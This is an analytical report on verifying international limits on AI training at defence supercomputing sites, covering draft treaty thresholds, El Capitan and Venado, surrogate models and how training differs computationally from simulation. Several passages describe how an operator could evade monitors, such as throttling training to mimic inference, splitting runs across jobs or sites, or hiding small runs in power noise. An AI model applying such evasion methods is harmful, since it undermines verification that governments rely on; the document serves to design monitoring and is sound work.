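# Distinguishing classified supercomputing from frontier AI training on monitored chips

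## What monitors at a defence facility would have to confirm

Several proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would limit the largest computations used to build AI models. Outside inspectors would check compliance by monitoring the specialised chips that run them. Defence laboratories use the same kind of chips to simulate nuclear weapons, process signals and do other classified work. If an agreement covered these laboratories, inspectors would have to confirm that the chips do only permitted work, and the laboratories would want the inspectors to learn nothing else.

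### Chips, training and inference

The chips are accelerators, which are processors, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), that do many arithmetic operations in parallel. Engineers measure computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single operations, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. NVIDIA's H100 chip can do 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, and its computing capacity is a common unit of comparison, called an "H100-equivalent".

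A present-day AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. A training run is the computation that sets or changes those weights. The chips run the model on a batch of examples, calculate how to adjust each weight to reduce the error, make the adjustments and move to the next batch. In a large run, thousands of chips split the examples and exchange results before each new round. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, put each cycle of computation and exchange at about a second. Inference means running the finished model with its weights unchanged, as when a chatbot answers a question. The size of a training run is the total FLOP it takes.

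A weapons simulation typically divides an object into small cells and calculates the pressure, temperature and motion in each cell, one short time step after another. This is very different from AI training on paper, but on the chip both consist of additions and multiplications on large arrays of numbers, and an accelerator runs whichever program its owner loads. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that even a large training run is hard to distinguish from other AI work at the chip level, because both consist of basic arithmetic. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, ran seventeen language models and twenty-five non-AI programs on a single NVIDIA H200, a close relative of the H100.

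### A draft agreement with numbers in it

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and want to postpone AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Under their treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring.

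They concede that the political will for this does not exist, and real diplomacy is still a long way from it. In September 2026 the US and China agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue in November (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The draft is still useful because it has thresholds and clauses to test a monitoring method against.

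Its limits apply to training runs. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must first give the Technical Body supervised access to all the training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing. Training above 10^24 FLOP is illegal, and further training of existing models is capped at 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese language model DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would start below the scale developers had already reached by 2025.

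Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or memory would have to sit in a declared facility, meaning a site that its government has reported to the Technical Body and opened to checks. The number 16 comes from a short calculation:

time = size of the run ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second that each chip achieves)

An H100 running at half its peak speed on 8-bit numbers performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. Sixteen of them reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24, which makes a banned run impractical outside the declared facilities. But a machine with 10,000 H100-equivalents inside a declared facility would reach 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day.

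Scher and colleagues found no "bright line" between AI chips and other chips, so they did not try to define one. Their treaty covers any cluster that exceeds the size limit and has chips an operator could configure to train or run AI. Their examples of covered clusters include "every supercomputer". The treaty therefore covers a weapons laboratory's machine even if it has never run a neural network. Monitoring under Article V should ensure that data centres do only non-AI work or permitted AI work, such as running old models.

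The thresholds count only training operations. A laboratory could use 10^26 FLOP to simulate explosions without breaking any rule, so high electricity use or a fully booked machine is not evidence of a violation. Monitors need some evidence of what kind of work the machine is doing.

Article VII is about how they might do so. The Technical Body may draw on:

- inspectors on site;
- tamper-proof cameras;
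- measurements of power, heat and network traffic from outside the chip;
- mechanisms on the chip itself, including remote switch-off;
- the operator's own declaration of its workloads;
- re-running declared workloads to see whether the declaration was accurate.

The list is open-ended. The Body may also restrict the chips by capping their speed, memory bandwidth or the links between them, or by limiting the numerical precision of their arithmetic. The limit on precision is meant specifically to separate AI from non-AI work, because physical simulation normally uses 64-bit (double-precision) numbers and AI training rarely does. If the Body decides that no available method gives enough assurance, the operator must power off the chips.

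Neither Article V nor Article VII exempts military or classified chips. The closest provision to an exemption is paragraph 5 of Article VII, which lets the Body vary its methods according to how likely a cluster is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. A sensitive site might get more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security around their visits. Only the commentary mentions militaries and intelligence agencies by name. Scher and colleagues acknowledge there that these institutions may want no monitoring at all, but answer that someone must still verify that their data centres are not being used for dangerous AI work. They add in a footnote that monitors should see what they need for verification but no military secrets, though the draft has no procedure for achieving both.

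Article X makes the task harder because it requires the Technical Body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. Each government would receive power recordings from the other's weapons laboratories. Any secrets in the data therefore have to be protected before the data reach the Technical Body.

### Two requirements and two errors

The monitor has to detect a forbidden training run while keeping the classified work secret. Scher and Thiergart describe the same goal for AI chips in general. The method should show that the chips are not part of a large training run, reveal as little as possible about what they are doing, and withstand a highly competent adversary.

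*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that each additional measure of assurance may expose something of strategic value, while efforts to limit the exposure leave uncertainty. Daley's example is the negotiation over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the negotiators needed on-site inspections, which could also be used for spying. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

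A monitor in a computing centre is also handicapped because the operator (the state or organisation that runs the facility) controls nearly everything in it. The operator owns the building, employs the staff and writes or installs the software, and the chips often come from its own country. Scher and colleagues note that NVIDIA, an American company, designs the vast majority of AI chips and that China has an emerging supply chain. A Chinese inspector at an American laboratory would therefore be examining American hardware, and would have to consider whether the supplier had built in a way to falsify the chips' readings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems for any check that relies on features inside the chip.

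Kimpson and colleagues conclude that on-chip logs, network taps and staff interviews all require monitors to trust hardware or people under the operator's control, whereas a power meter that the monitor clamps around an input cable does not. But the operator still controls what the chips do, which affects the meter's readings. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a state could slow its training by 20% to make it resemble inference, and would consider that slowdown acceptable.

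A monitor can miss a forbidden training run or wrongly accuse a facility of training. Kimpson and colleagues treat this as a statistical test. The default assumption is that the facility is running its declared workload, the alternative is that it is training, and the detector uses meter readings to choose between them. The false alarm rate is the share of permitted work that the detector labels as training. With the same data, a more sensitive detector catches more forbidden runs but also raises more false alarms.

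Even a low false alarm rate can be troublesome in continuous use. One of the settings that Kimpson and colleagues tested on simulated power data allows false alarms in 1% of five-minute observations. A day has 288 such periods, so a single meter would raise about three false alarms daily. They also pool the observations over a day and set the rate at 0.1%, but a hundred meters would still raise a false alarm roughly every ten days. The permitted work in those calculations is mainly AI inference, whereas at a weapons laboratory it would be simulation, for which the rate could be quite different. They warn that their method detects a regular cycle in the power draw, so any other program with a similar cycle also sets it off.

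If monitors miss a training run, its owner may end up with a model that can be copied and used, and it is too late to prevent the training. Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous training in advance for this reason, since controls on inference would have to be more invasive. If monitors wrongly accuse a state, their Article XI gives it 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to clarify. A state that loses the dispute may face sanctions, extra monitoring or the loss of its chips, and the last resort under Article XII includes military action to destroy AI hardware.

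Baker and colleagues propose gentler steps for ambiguous findings, starting with a request for clarification and moving to a focused investigation, then more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown and partial penalties. This sequence is sensible for a commercial data centre. At a classified one, even the request for clarification is a problem, because the natural way to clear up a suspicious reading is to explain which program was running. Each false alarm puts pressure on the operator to reveal classified information, so a monitor that wanted that information would have a motive to raise alarms.

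### Three claims a monitor might test

How much a monitor needs to learn depends on what it is trying to confirm. Monitoring proposals tend to conflate three claims: that the workload is not training, that it is not a large training run, and that it is the declared program.

To test the claim "this is not training", a monitor only has to sort the work into a few broad classes, such as training, inference and everything else. This is workload classification, which infers the type of computation from measurements without reading code or data. Gargiulo and Kulp attempt it from five-second recordings of one chip's power draw. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses measurements that the chip reports about itself, and also covers operators who try to deceive the classifier.

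Monitors could rule out a large training run by confirming that no chip at the facility is ever used for training, but a law-abiding laboratory might fail this test. The draft defines training broadly enough to include fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and it does not restrict training below 10^22 FLOP. A laboratory that trains a small network to recognise radar echoes would therefore fail without breaking any rule.

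To confirm that a laboratory is not carrying out a large training run, the monitor must estimate how many chips took part in any training it finds, how fast they worked and for how long. It must also know which stretches of work belong to the same model, because an operator could pause a run and resume it a week later or, as Scher and Thiergart warn, split it among several smaller data centres that each look harmless. The monitor therefore has to combine records across chips, days and sites, and these records also show how the laboratory divides its machine among its jobs.

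One way to avoid much of this is to divide chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Scher and Thiergart suggest this so that the groups cannot exchange results fast enough for an efficient large training run. They caution that the limit may stop working as developers find training methods that need less communication between groups. The arrangement suits a company serving a chatbot, but it would severely slow any simulation that needs thousands of tightly linked chips.

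The draft's ban on large runs depends on an observation by Baker and colleagues that a monitor verifying a ban on certain kinds of AI development need not check the details of other declared uses. It can be enough to establish how much computing went to AI development and how much to everything else. One way to do this is compute accounting, which checks that verified work adds up to the chip time used.

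**"This is the declared program."** A monitor might want this stronger assurance because an operator can disguise training as another class of work, and imitating one particular program should be harder. But the monitor then needs something to compare the measurements with. Scher and Thiergart describe an inspector who reads the code while recording the chip's power draw, and afterwards checks only that later recordings match. They also discuss re-running parts of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines how to verify this claim for AI programs. It cites work on nuclear warhead inspection, where inspectors also choose between checking an object for some property and comparing it with a reference item.

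For a weapons code, the reference is either the secret code or a recording of it running. A match shows only that the operator ran what it declared. The monitor must still establish that the declared program is permitted, which is a separate step in the scheme of Baker and colleagues. They devote only a short appendix to non-AI work on AI chips. The operator could move the work to other processors, or do the same task with a neural network and have it verified as AI. Otherwise, the two sides could develop a verification protocol for that workload, or classify it as non-AI from its code, data movements or cluster layout. Open inspection is an option only where the work is not sensitive.

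In each of the three cases, the monitor could agree to receive only a pass or fail, which Baker and colleagues recommend as the smallest possible disclosure. This would limit what leaves the building, but the measuring device would still need a few seconds of power draw to recognise a class of work, weeks of linked records to determine the size of a run, and a description of the program itself to confirm a declaration. The laboratory would have to trust the device with all of this information, and the monitor would have to trust that the laboratory had not tampered with the device.

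## What classified supercomputers are publicly known to run

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992. Since then its weapons laboratories have relied on experiments and computer simulation to judge whether ageing warheads still work. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency responsible for the warheads, pays for the laboratories' largest computers through its Advanced Simulation and Computing programme. According to the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the programme also writes the weapons codes, which are simulation programs that contribute to a yearly report to the President and Congress on the stockpile's reliability.

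The codes are secret, but the laboratories publish a fair amount about the machines. The laboratories already run AI alongside the simulations on some of them, and NNSA wants to expand its use.

### El Capitan

The largest of these machines is El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The laboratory lists 46,080 AMD MI300A chips, each combining ordinary processor cores and a GPU in one package. Each node (a single computer within the larger machine) has four of these chips, and the system draws 36 megawatts at full load. Older accounts give a lower count. Lockwood, in *El Capitan*, counts 44,544 chips at the machine's debut in November 2024, and the laboratory has enlarged it since.

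El Capitan's peak speed in double precision, which physical simulation normally needs, is 2.9 exaFLOP per second (an exaFLOP is 10^18 FLOP). Livermore puts its peak at 18.2 exaFLOP per second in half precision, the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. That may be an underestimate, because AMD rates a single MI300A at 981 trillion half-precision FLOP per second, nearly the same as an H100. At that rate, the whole machine would reach about 45 exaFLOP per second. Measured speeds are lower. TOP500, which ranks the world's fastest computers, lists El Capitan at 1.809 exaFLOP per second on its double-precision test, and HotHardware's *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally* reports 16.7 exaFLOP per second on a test that mixes high and low precision.

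El Capitan has between 18,000 and 46,000 H100-equivalents, depending on which peak figure one accepts. Monitoring under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts at 16 H100-equivalents.

El Capitan's declared purpose is to model weapons in fine detail and estimate the uncertainty in their performance (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025) adds "a variety of other unspecified simulations" to the stockpile work. According to *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025), the laboratory accepted the hardware in October 2024, gave the first users access over an unclassified network, and moved the machine to the classified environment in March 2025. A smaller system, Tuolumne, has a tenth as many of the same chips and remains open for unclassified research. A monitor could therefore test a detection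 method on the same chips without access to weapons code.

The acceptance tests give some idea of what the laboratory expected to run. LeGendre and Bertsch list fourteen, most of them physics: fluid flow, molecular motion, particle transport through matter and a climate model. One of the others is LBANN, a neural-network program, and another analyses large data sets. The engineers also tuned the software that starts jobs across thousands of nodes, partly to help "AI-centric workflows". For the demonstrations they used unclassified codes from the weapons programme. One of these, Ares, simulated fluids mixing on a grid of 97.5 billion cells using 2,048 nodes, less than a fifth of the machine.

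This is good evidence that El Capitan can run both kinds of work, but it shows little about the proportions. LeGendre and Bertsch include a chart of jobs by size from 1 January to 16 March 2025, the last weeks before the machine became classified. For the period since, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory publishes the rules for using the machine in its user guide, *El Capitan*. An ordinary job may take up to 4,150 nodes for 24 hours, and anyone who wants more nodes has to apply.

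### Venado and its successors

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico is more open about AI. Its Venado supercomputer, built in 2024, has 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips, whose GPUs are the same generation as the H100. In its first year, scientists used it for unclassified research on materials, disease and the power grid. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in January 2025 to install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado. The laboratory announced at the time that Venado would move to a classified network and serve researchers from all three American nuclear weapons laboratories: Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia.

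By August 2025 the machine had moved and was running OpenAI's o3 model. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) says its new work includes studying the ageing of plutonium and protection against biological threats. In the same announcement, NNSA's acting head said the agency uses AI more widely to analyse diagnostic data, optimise experiments and improve how its facilities run.

Answering questions with o3 is inference, which the draft treaty would treat far more leniently than training. A monitor would want to know how much of Venado the model occupies and whether anyone at the laboratory trains it further on classified material, but the laboratory disclosed neither.

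The next machines are meant for both simulation and AI. Los Alamos National Laboratory expects Mission to begin operating in 2027, and says it will replace Crossroads and run "exclusively in the classified space". The laboratory plans to use Mission's AI capabilities to support modelling and simulation. NVIDIA says the machine will combine GPU nodes with 2,300 stand-alone CPUs. In *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026), the laboratory also announces two companion machines, Vision and Veritas, and expects full deployment of Mission and Vision in 2027 and 2028.

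The first part of Mission, called Starlight, is due before the end of 2026 and has two racks of 72 NVIDIA Rubin GPUs each. Los Alamos expects each Rubin to deliver more than twelve times the "AI performance" of a Hopper GPU in Venado. If that holds for training, the two racks would match over 1,700 of Venado's GPUs, about two-thirds of the total. A monitor who estimates AI capacity from floor space or chip count would soon be badly wrong.

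The laboratory also plans to use these systems for "agentic" work, in which an AI model carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. In a simulation programme, such a model might choose the settings for a calculation, run it, and use the result to choose the settings for the next calculation. The same chips could then switch between inference and simulation many times a day.

Not every new machine is built around AI. Livermore's Lynx cluster entered service in June 2026 and will take some classified work. A laboratory representative quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* (2026) called conventional supercomputing its "bread and butter" and said staff were still working out how to bring AI into it.

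### Neural networks inside the simulations

Chatbots are the most visible use of AI at the weapons laboratories, but a monitor would probably have more trouble with surrogate models, which are neural networks that replace a slow part of a simulation. Scientists run the detailed calculation many times with different inputs, train a network to predict the outputs, and then use the network in place of the calculation because it takes a fraction of the time. The project therefore includes simulation, training and inference, and all three may run on one machine under one classified project name.

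Adding machine learning to weapons simulation is established NNSA policy. NNSA's *AI National Defense Strategy* (2024) followed several years of exploratory projects and calls on the simulation programme to add machine learning to its existing codes quickly. The Department of Energy's *AI*, an overview of its national security work, states that surrogates are already speeding up weapons simulations dramatically and helping to build "digital twins", computer replicas of existing weapons used to predict how they age. According to The Washington Times (2025), a nominee for a senior NNSA post told the Senate that the agency uses AI in maintaining and modernising every warhead in the current stockpile. In June 2026, NNSA presented Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle that its engineers had developed with AI, supercomputing and 3D printing (NNSA, 2026).

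In a 2025 slide deck, Bremer, a Livermore researcher, lists the classified El Capitan among the laboratory's new computing opportunities for AI, but writes that language models will not meet many of the key needs of simulation. He expects simulations to remain a main source of data, and large sets of three-dimensional design calculations to depend on AI to connect processes at different scales. If he is right, simulation and AI work will become more intertwined, and a laboratory could not easily separate them for an inspector.

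NNSA also appears to want to develop larger models on secret data. On 1 December 2025 NNSA (2025) asked AI companies, cloud providers and universities for ideas on "Classified AI Development and Deployment", preparing data for AI training, and building and improving models. It wants partners to help develop "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering". The request came a week after a presidential order launched the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up science with AI. Scientific American reports that Genesis will apply AI to old records, including the results of classified experiments and weapons tests. Congress has separately given NNSA $115 million to speed up its nuclear security work through AI, about a fifth of what El Capitan cost.

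An agency that asks for help with classified AI development and training data is probably planning to train models in secret, and a treaty would have to allow for that. However, a request for ideas does not commit the agency to anything, NNSA's announcement did not give a model size, and searching an archive with a finished model involves no training.

### Other agencies and other countries

The US defence department runs its own supercomputing centres through its High Performance Computing Modernization Program. Army, navy and air force researchers use them to design ships, aircraft and weapons and to forecast conditions at sea, and some of the machines handle classified work. Britain and France have also stopped testing nuclear weapons and rely on simulation, which Britain runs at its Atomic Weapons Establishment and France runs in the military division of its Atomic Energy Commission.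 The mix of work at Livermore or Los Alamos doesn't reliably indicate the mix at any of these places.

China's most visible machine is LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen. It has led the TOP500 ranking since June 2026 and stayed ahead of El Capitan in November with 2.198 exaFLOP per second in double precision, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). A place in the ranking is not evidence of military use, but the US Commerce Department put the Shenzhen centre and six other Chinese computing organisations on its trade blacklist in April 2021, accusing them of helping to build supercomputers for military purposes. Inspectors would have to decide whether such a centre is a civilian site, a defence site or both.

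LineShine also appears to have no accelerators. TOP500 infers this from the machine's result on the mixed-precision test, 7.92 exaFLOP per second, which is less than four times its double-precision speed. Even at half the mixed-precision speed, a training run would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days. Training software may run much slower than that on conventional processors, but a monitor could not ignore the machine just because it lacks GPUs.

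Intelligence work and signal processing, which means extracting information from radar, sonar or radio signals, have the least public information. According to the Department of Energy's budget request, the weapons simulation programme works with the intelligence agencies on nonproliferation, emergency response and nuclear forensics, the tracing of radioactive material to its source. Under Genesis, AI would also search satellite images and sensor data for signs of illicit nuclear activity, making this intelligence task an AI task too. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, does not publish a list of its computers or the jobs they run. Outsiders cannot tell how much of such a machine's time goes to signal processing, code-breaking or neural networks, so a monitor would start without knowing what normal use looks like.

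### How little of a machine a training run needs

Because the weapons laboratories already train neural networks, monitors there would have to judge the size of each run. The table shows how long different parts of these machines would take to reach the draft treaty's two thresholds. The calculations use a training speed of 50% of peak half-precision speed, with Livermore's lower figure for El Capitan and the H100's speed for each of Venado's GPUs.

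| Chips used for training | Time to 10^22 FLOP (approval required) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (banned above this) |
|---|---|---|
| All of El Capitan | 18 minutes | 30 hours |
| Largest ordinary job on El Capitan (4,150 nodes) | 51 minutes | 3.5 days |
| 1% of El Capitan | 30 hours | 127 days |
| All of Venado | 2.2 hours | 9 days |

Using AMD's figure would shorten the times for El Capitan by about 60%. A real run might take longer because it could fall well short of half of peak speed.

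On these assumptions, no single ordinary job on El Capitan could reach the ban threshold, because each must stop after 24 hours. Four consecutive jobs could, if each continued from the weights saved by the last. All four would appear legal to a monitor who looks at one job at a time, though each would have needed approval.

Monitoring is just as difficult at the bottom of the range. A small team using 1% of El Capitan would pass 10^22 FLOP in little more than a day and could pass 10^24 in about four months. It would draw roughly 0.4 of the machine's 36 megawatts, which a meter on the building's main supply could easily miss as power use by other jobs rises and falls. Monitors would need measurements from individual nodes or groups of nodes, which are more revealing.

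A surrogate model could exceed the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP for ordinary reasons. The approval procedure, which was written for AI companies, would then give inspectors from a rival state access to the model's training data. If the surrogate approximates a weapons calculation, those data are the results of weapons calculations, which are some of the laboratory's most sensitive files. The laboratory could keep every surrogate below the threshold, or the parties could write a separate procedure for training on classified data. In both cases, someone would have to verify the size of the training run without seeing what the network learns.

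NNSA's "self-improving" models would also make it harder to count training compute. Such a model might train a little after each batch of simulations, for months, inside the same program that runs them. If monitors added up all the updates, a model that trained continuously on 1% of El Capitan would reach the draft's 10^23 FLOP limit on further training in under two weeks. If they counted each update as a separate run, the model might never reach the limit, but a forbidden model trained the same way might not reach it either.

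## How simulation, signal processing and AI training differ as computations

A monitor who isn't allowed to read a laboratory's code has to recognise AI training by how it uses the chips. Training, simulation and signal processing make different demands on arithmetic units, memory and network links, so a monitor could in principle tell them apart by measuring these demands. But each difference has exceptions, and newer chips and simulation methods are creating more.

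### One step of each computation

Training repeats the same step hundreds of thousands or millions of times. Each step consists of a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer update (desh2608, 2025, notes on a Hugging Face training manual). When many chips share the work, they exchange results before the update.

In the forward pass, the chips run the model on a batch, which for a modern language model contains 4 to 60 million tokens (words or parts of words). Each layer multiplies a matrix of numbers representing the text by a matrix of weights. This takes about two FLOP for each weight and each token, one multiplication and one addition.

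The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and calculates the gradient, meaning how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Each matrix multiplication in the forward pass leads to two in the backward pass, so the backward pass takes about twice as many FLOP. This gives a simple estimate:

size of a training run ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 7 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute. Course material from Linköping University (2025) gives about 8 × 10^23. This fairly small model from 2024 would fall just below the draft treaty's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

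In the simplest arrangement, every chip has a full copy of the model and works on its own part of the batch. At the end of each step, the chips add up their gradients so that every copy makes the same change, as Narayanan describes in lecture slides. This operation, called an all-reduce, returns the total to every chip. If each gradient takes 4 bytes, a model with 8 billion weights has 32 GB to combine at every step. No chip can move on until the slowest has finished, so they all switch between computing and communicating at the same time (*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026)).

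The optimizer update then adjusts each weight, using the new gradient and running averages of earlier ones. It involves little arithmetic but a lot of memory. Narayanan counts 18 bytes per weight: 2 for the 16-bit weight itself, 4 for its gradient, and 12 for a 32-bit copy of the weight and the two running averages. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4, with 340 billion weights, therefore needs 6,120 GB, or the memory of 77 H100s. Developers have to split such a model across chips, which then also exchange data during the forward pass.

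Simulation also repeats a step, but a quite different one. A program that models heat spreading through a solid block, for example, divides the block into cells and gives each chip a region. In the local update, the chip calculates each cell's new temperature from its old temperature and those of its six neighbours. This pattern is called a stencil, and in its simplest form it takes eight FLOP per cell.

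To update the cells at the edge of its region, a chip needs temperatures from the adjacent regions, so each chip sends its outer layer of cells to its neighbours. For a region of 512 × 512 × 512 cells in double precision, the outer layers make up about 13 MB of the region's 1 GB.

Many simulations also need a global solve, in which the program solves one large set of equations for all the cells, because pressure or heat can link distant cells within a single time step. The program usually starts from a guess and improves it over many rounds. In each round, neighbouring chips again exchange the values at their edges, and all the chips add up a few numbers to measure the guess's remaining error. This sum is also an all-reduce, but of a few bytes instead of 32 GB.

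A signal-processing program for radar or sonar cuts a stream of samples into blocks. A Fourier transform turns each block from values over time into the strengths of the frequencies it contains. The program multiplies these by a filter that suppresses noise or picks out the expected echo, transforms the result back and marks any peaks. The standard way to compute the transform, the fast Fourier transform (FFT), takes about 5N log₂N FLOP for N samples, or about 51,000 for a block of 1,024. When a transform is too large for one chip, every chip working on it has to send part of its data to every other between rounds of computation, which is called an all-to-all exchange.

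| | AI training | Grid-based simulation | Fourier-based signal processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | 8-bit or 16-bit, with 32-bit for sums and updates | Mostly 64-bit | Mostly 32-bit or shorter |
| Matrix multiplication | Nearly all of the arithmetic | Usually little | Little |
| FLOP per byte of memory traffic | Hundreds or thousands | About 0.5 for a simple stencil | About 1.6 to 3 |
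| Exchange between chips | Gigabytes at every step | Edges with neighbours, and a few bytes among all chips | All-to-all, if the transform spans several chips |
| Rhythm | A cycle of about a second | Regular time steps, from milliseconds to minutes | Set by the sensor |
| Duration | Days to months | Minutes to weeks | As long as the sensor runs |

### Arithmetic and memory traffic

Engineers compare programs by their arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP a program performs for each byte it moves to or from the chip's main memory. In the roofline model, as ATPESC (2026), a supercomputing course at Argonne National Laboratory, teaches it, this number sets an upper limit on speed:

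attainable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

The two limits meet at the chip's machine balance, its peak arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth limits a program that does fewer operations per byte of data moved than this ratio; otherwise the limit is arithmetic speed.

If the neighbours' values are already in fast memory on the chip, the simple stencil does eight FLOP per cell and moves 16 bytes, reading one 64-bit number and writing another. Its intensity is 0.5 FLOP per byte, however large the grid. Each pass of a double-precision FFT over lines of 1,024 points has an intensity of about 1.6. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes 2n³ FLOP and involves 3n² numbers, so the intensity rises with n. With 16-bit numbers and n = 4,096, it is nearly 1,400. Training has a high intensity because a deep learning model is effectively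 a set of matrix multiplications (How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*).

Despite this gap, arithmetic intensity alone does not even separate training from inference. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of neural-network inference on an H100 and compared their arithmetic intensity with that of training. They found that 101 configurations, about 35%, fell within the training range. Image-recognition networks moved into the range when they processed larger batches. Language models matched the arithmetic intensity of training almost exactly while reading a prompt, but were limited by memory while generating text. Rahman and Tajdari concluded that a monitor has to look at how the measurements change over time.

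Their sweep covered six families of neural-network inference and no physics codes, so it gives no estimate of how many simulations would fall in the training range. Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Minos*, where they measured how heavily a range of programs used the arithmetic units and memory of NVIDIA A100 GPUs and sorted the programs into three groups. LAMMPS, a widely used molecular dynamics code, was in the compute-intensive group with inference on the language model Llama 2. A Llama 2 training run was in the memory-intensive group with the materials code LSMS. A monitor who identified training by heavy use of the arithmetic units would therefore have misclassified both LAMMPS and the Llama 2 training run. However, that training run was small and had to be shortened, so it may not represent a large one.

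Some programs fell into different groups depending on their input. DeePMD, which applies deep learning to molecular dynamics, was compute-intensive in one configuration and a hybrid in another. Knowing a program's name is therefore not enough to predict its measurements.

### Number formats

The case for using matrix multiplication as a marker of AI was strong in 2020. *Matrix Engines for High Performance Computing* (2020) covers 77 supercomputing benchmarks, only ten of which multiplied matrices or called a library for dense linear algebra. If each benchmark had an equal share of a machine's time, matrix multiplication would take up 3.5% of the total. The main exception was Linpack, the test behind the TOP500 ranking, which spent 77% of its time multiplying matrices.

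The pattern still holds for conventional codes. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) profiles eleven applications and benchmarks on an AMD accelerator, including codes for fluid flow, particle transport and heat conduction. Double-precision matrix multiplication was not the dominant operation in ten of the eleven.

Number format now distinguishes simulation from AI training less reliably than it did. One of the fluid codes that Jain and colleagues ran used 32-bit numbers throughout. Other programs mix formats. A mixed-precision solver finds an approximate solution quickly in a short format, calculates the remaining error in double precision, solves for a correction and repeats until the error is small enough. El Capitan runs the mixed-precision test, which uses this method, about nine times as fast as ordinary Linpack.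 In *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026), Agullo, Anzt and colleagues expect more programs to generate candidate solutions in low precision and then check or refine them. They also list phases that may not need full precision, such as coarse models and random proposals in Monte Carlo simulation.

Chip makers are pushing simulation the same way. NVIDIA's B200 can do about 40 trillion FLOP per second in native double precision, on circuits built for 64-bit numbers. Its successor, the B300, can do only about 1.3 trillion. NVIDIA's Rubin goes back up to 33 trillion, while AMD's MI455X offers 5 trillion. The B300's machine balance is therefore only 0.16 FLOP per byte in double precision, compared with 625 in 8-bit floating point (FP8). Even the simple stencil, with an intensity of 0.5, is now limited by arithmetic speed rather than memory. Matsuoka (2026), in *FP8 is All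 You Need (Part 1)*, calculates that the B300's memory could supply data for 4 trillion FLOP per second at that intensity, three times what its 64-bit circuits can handle.

Świrydowicz and colleagues estimate that arithmetic speed would limit about 50 of the 131 routines they profiled on Rubin, and about 100 on the MI455X. The same code would behave differently on a new generation of chips, so a monitor could not reuse a reference profile from the previous generation.

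### Double precision from 8-bit arithmetic

Programmers can get around the shortage by emulating double precision on the low-precision matrix units built for AI. The leading method is the Ozaki scheme. Its original version cuts each long number into short slices, multiplies the slices separately and adds up the products. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) shows how to do this on FP8 units.

A newer version, Ozaki II, scales the numbers to integers and works with remainders. To multiply 5 by 11, for example, one can divide both by 7, which leaves remainders of 5 and 4. Their product is 20, which leaves 6 when divided by 7. The same procedure with 9 leaves 1. The only number below 63 that leaves 6 when divided by 7 and 1 when divided by 9 is 55, the product of 5 and 11. Ozaki II uses 15 or 16 divisors that each fit into 8 bits, so one double-precision matrix multiplication becomes 15 or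 16 matrix multiplications on the units that AI uses.

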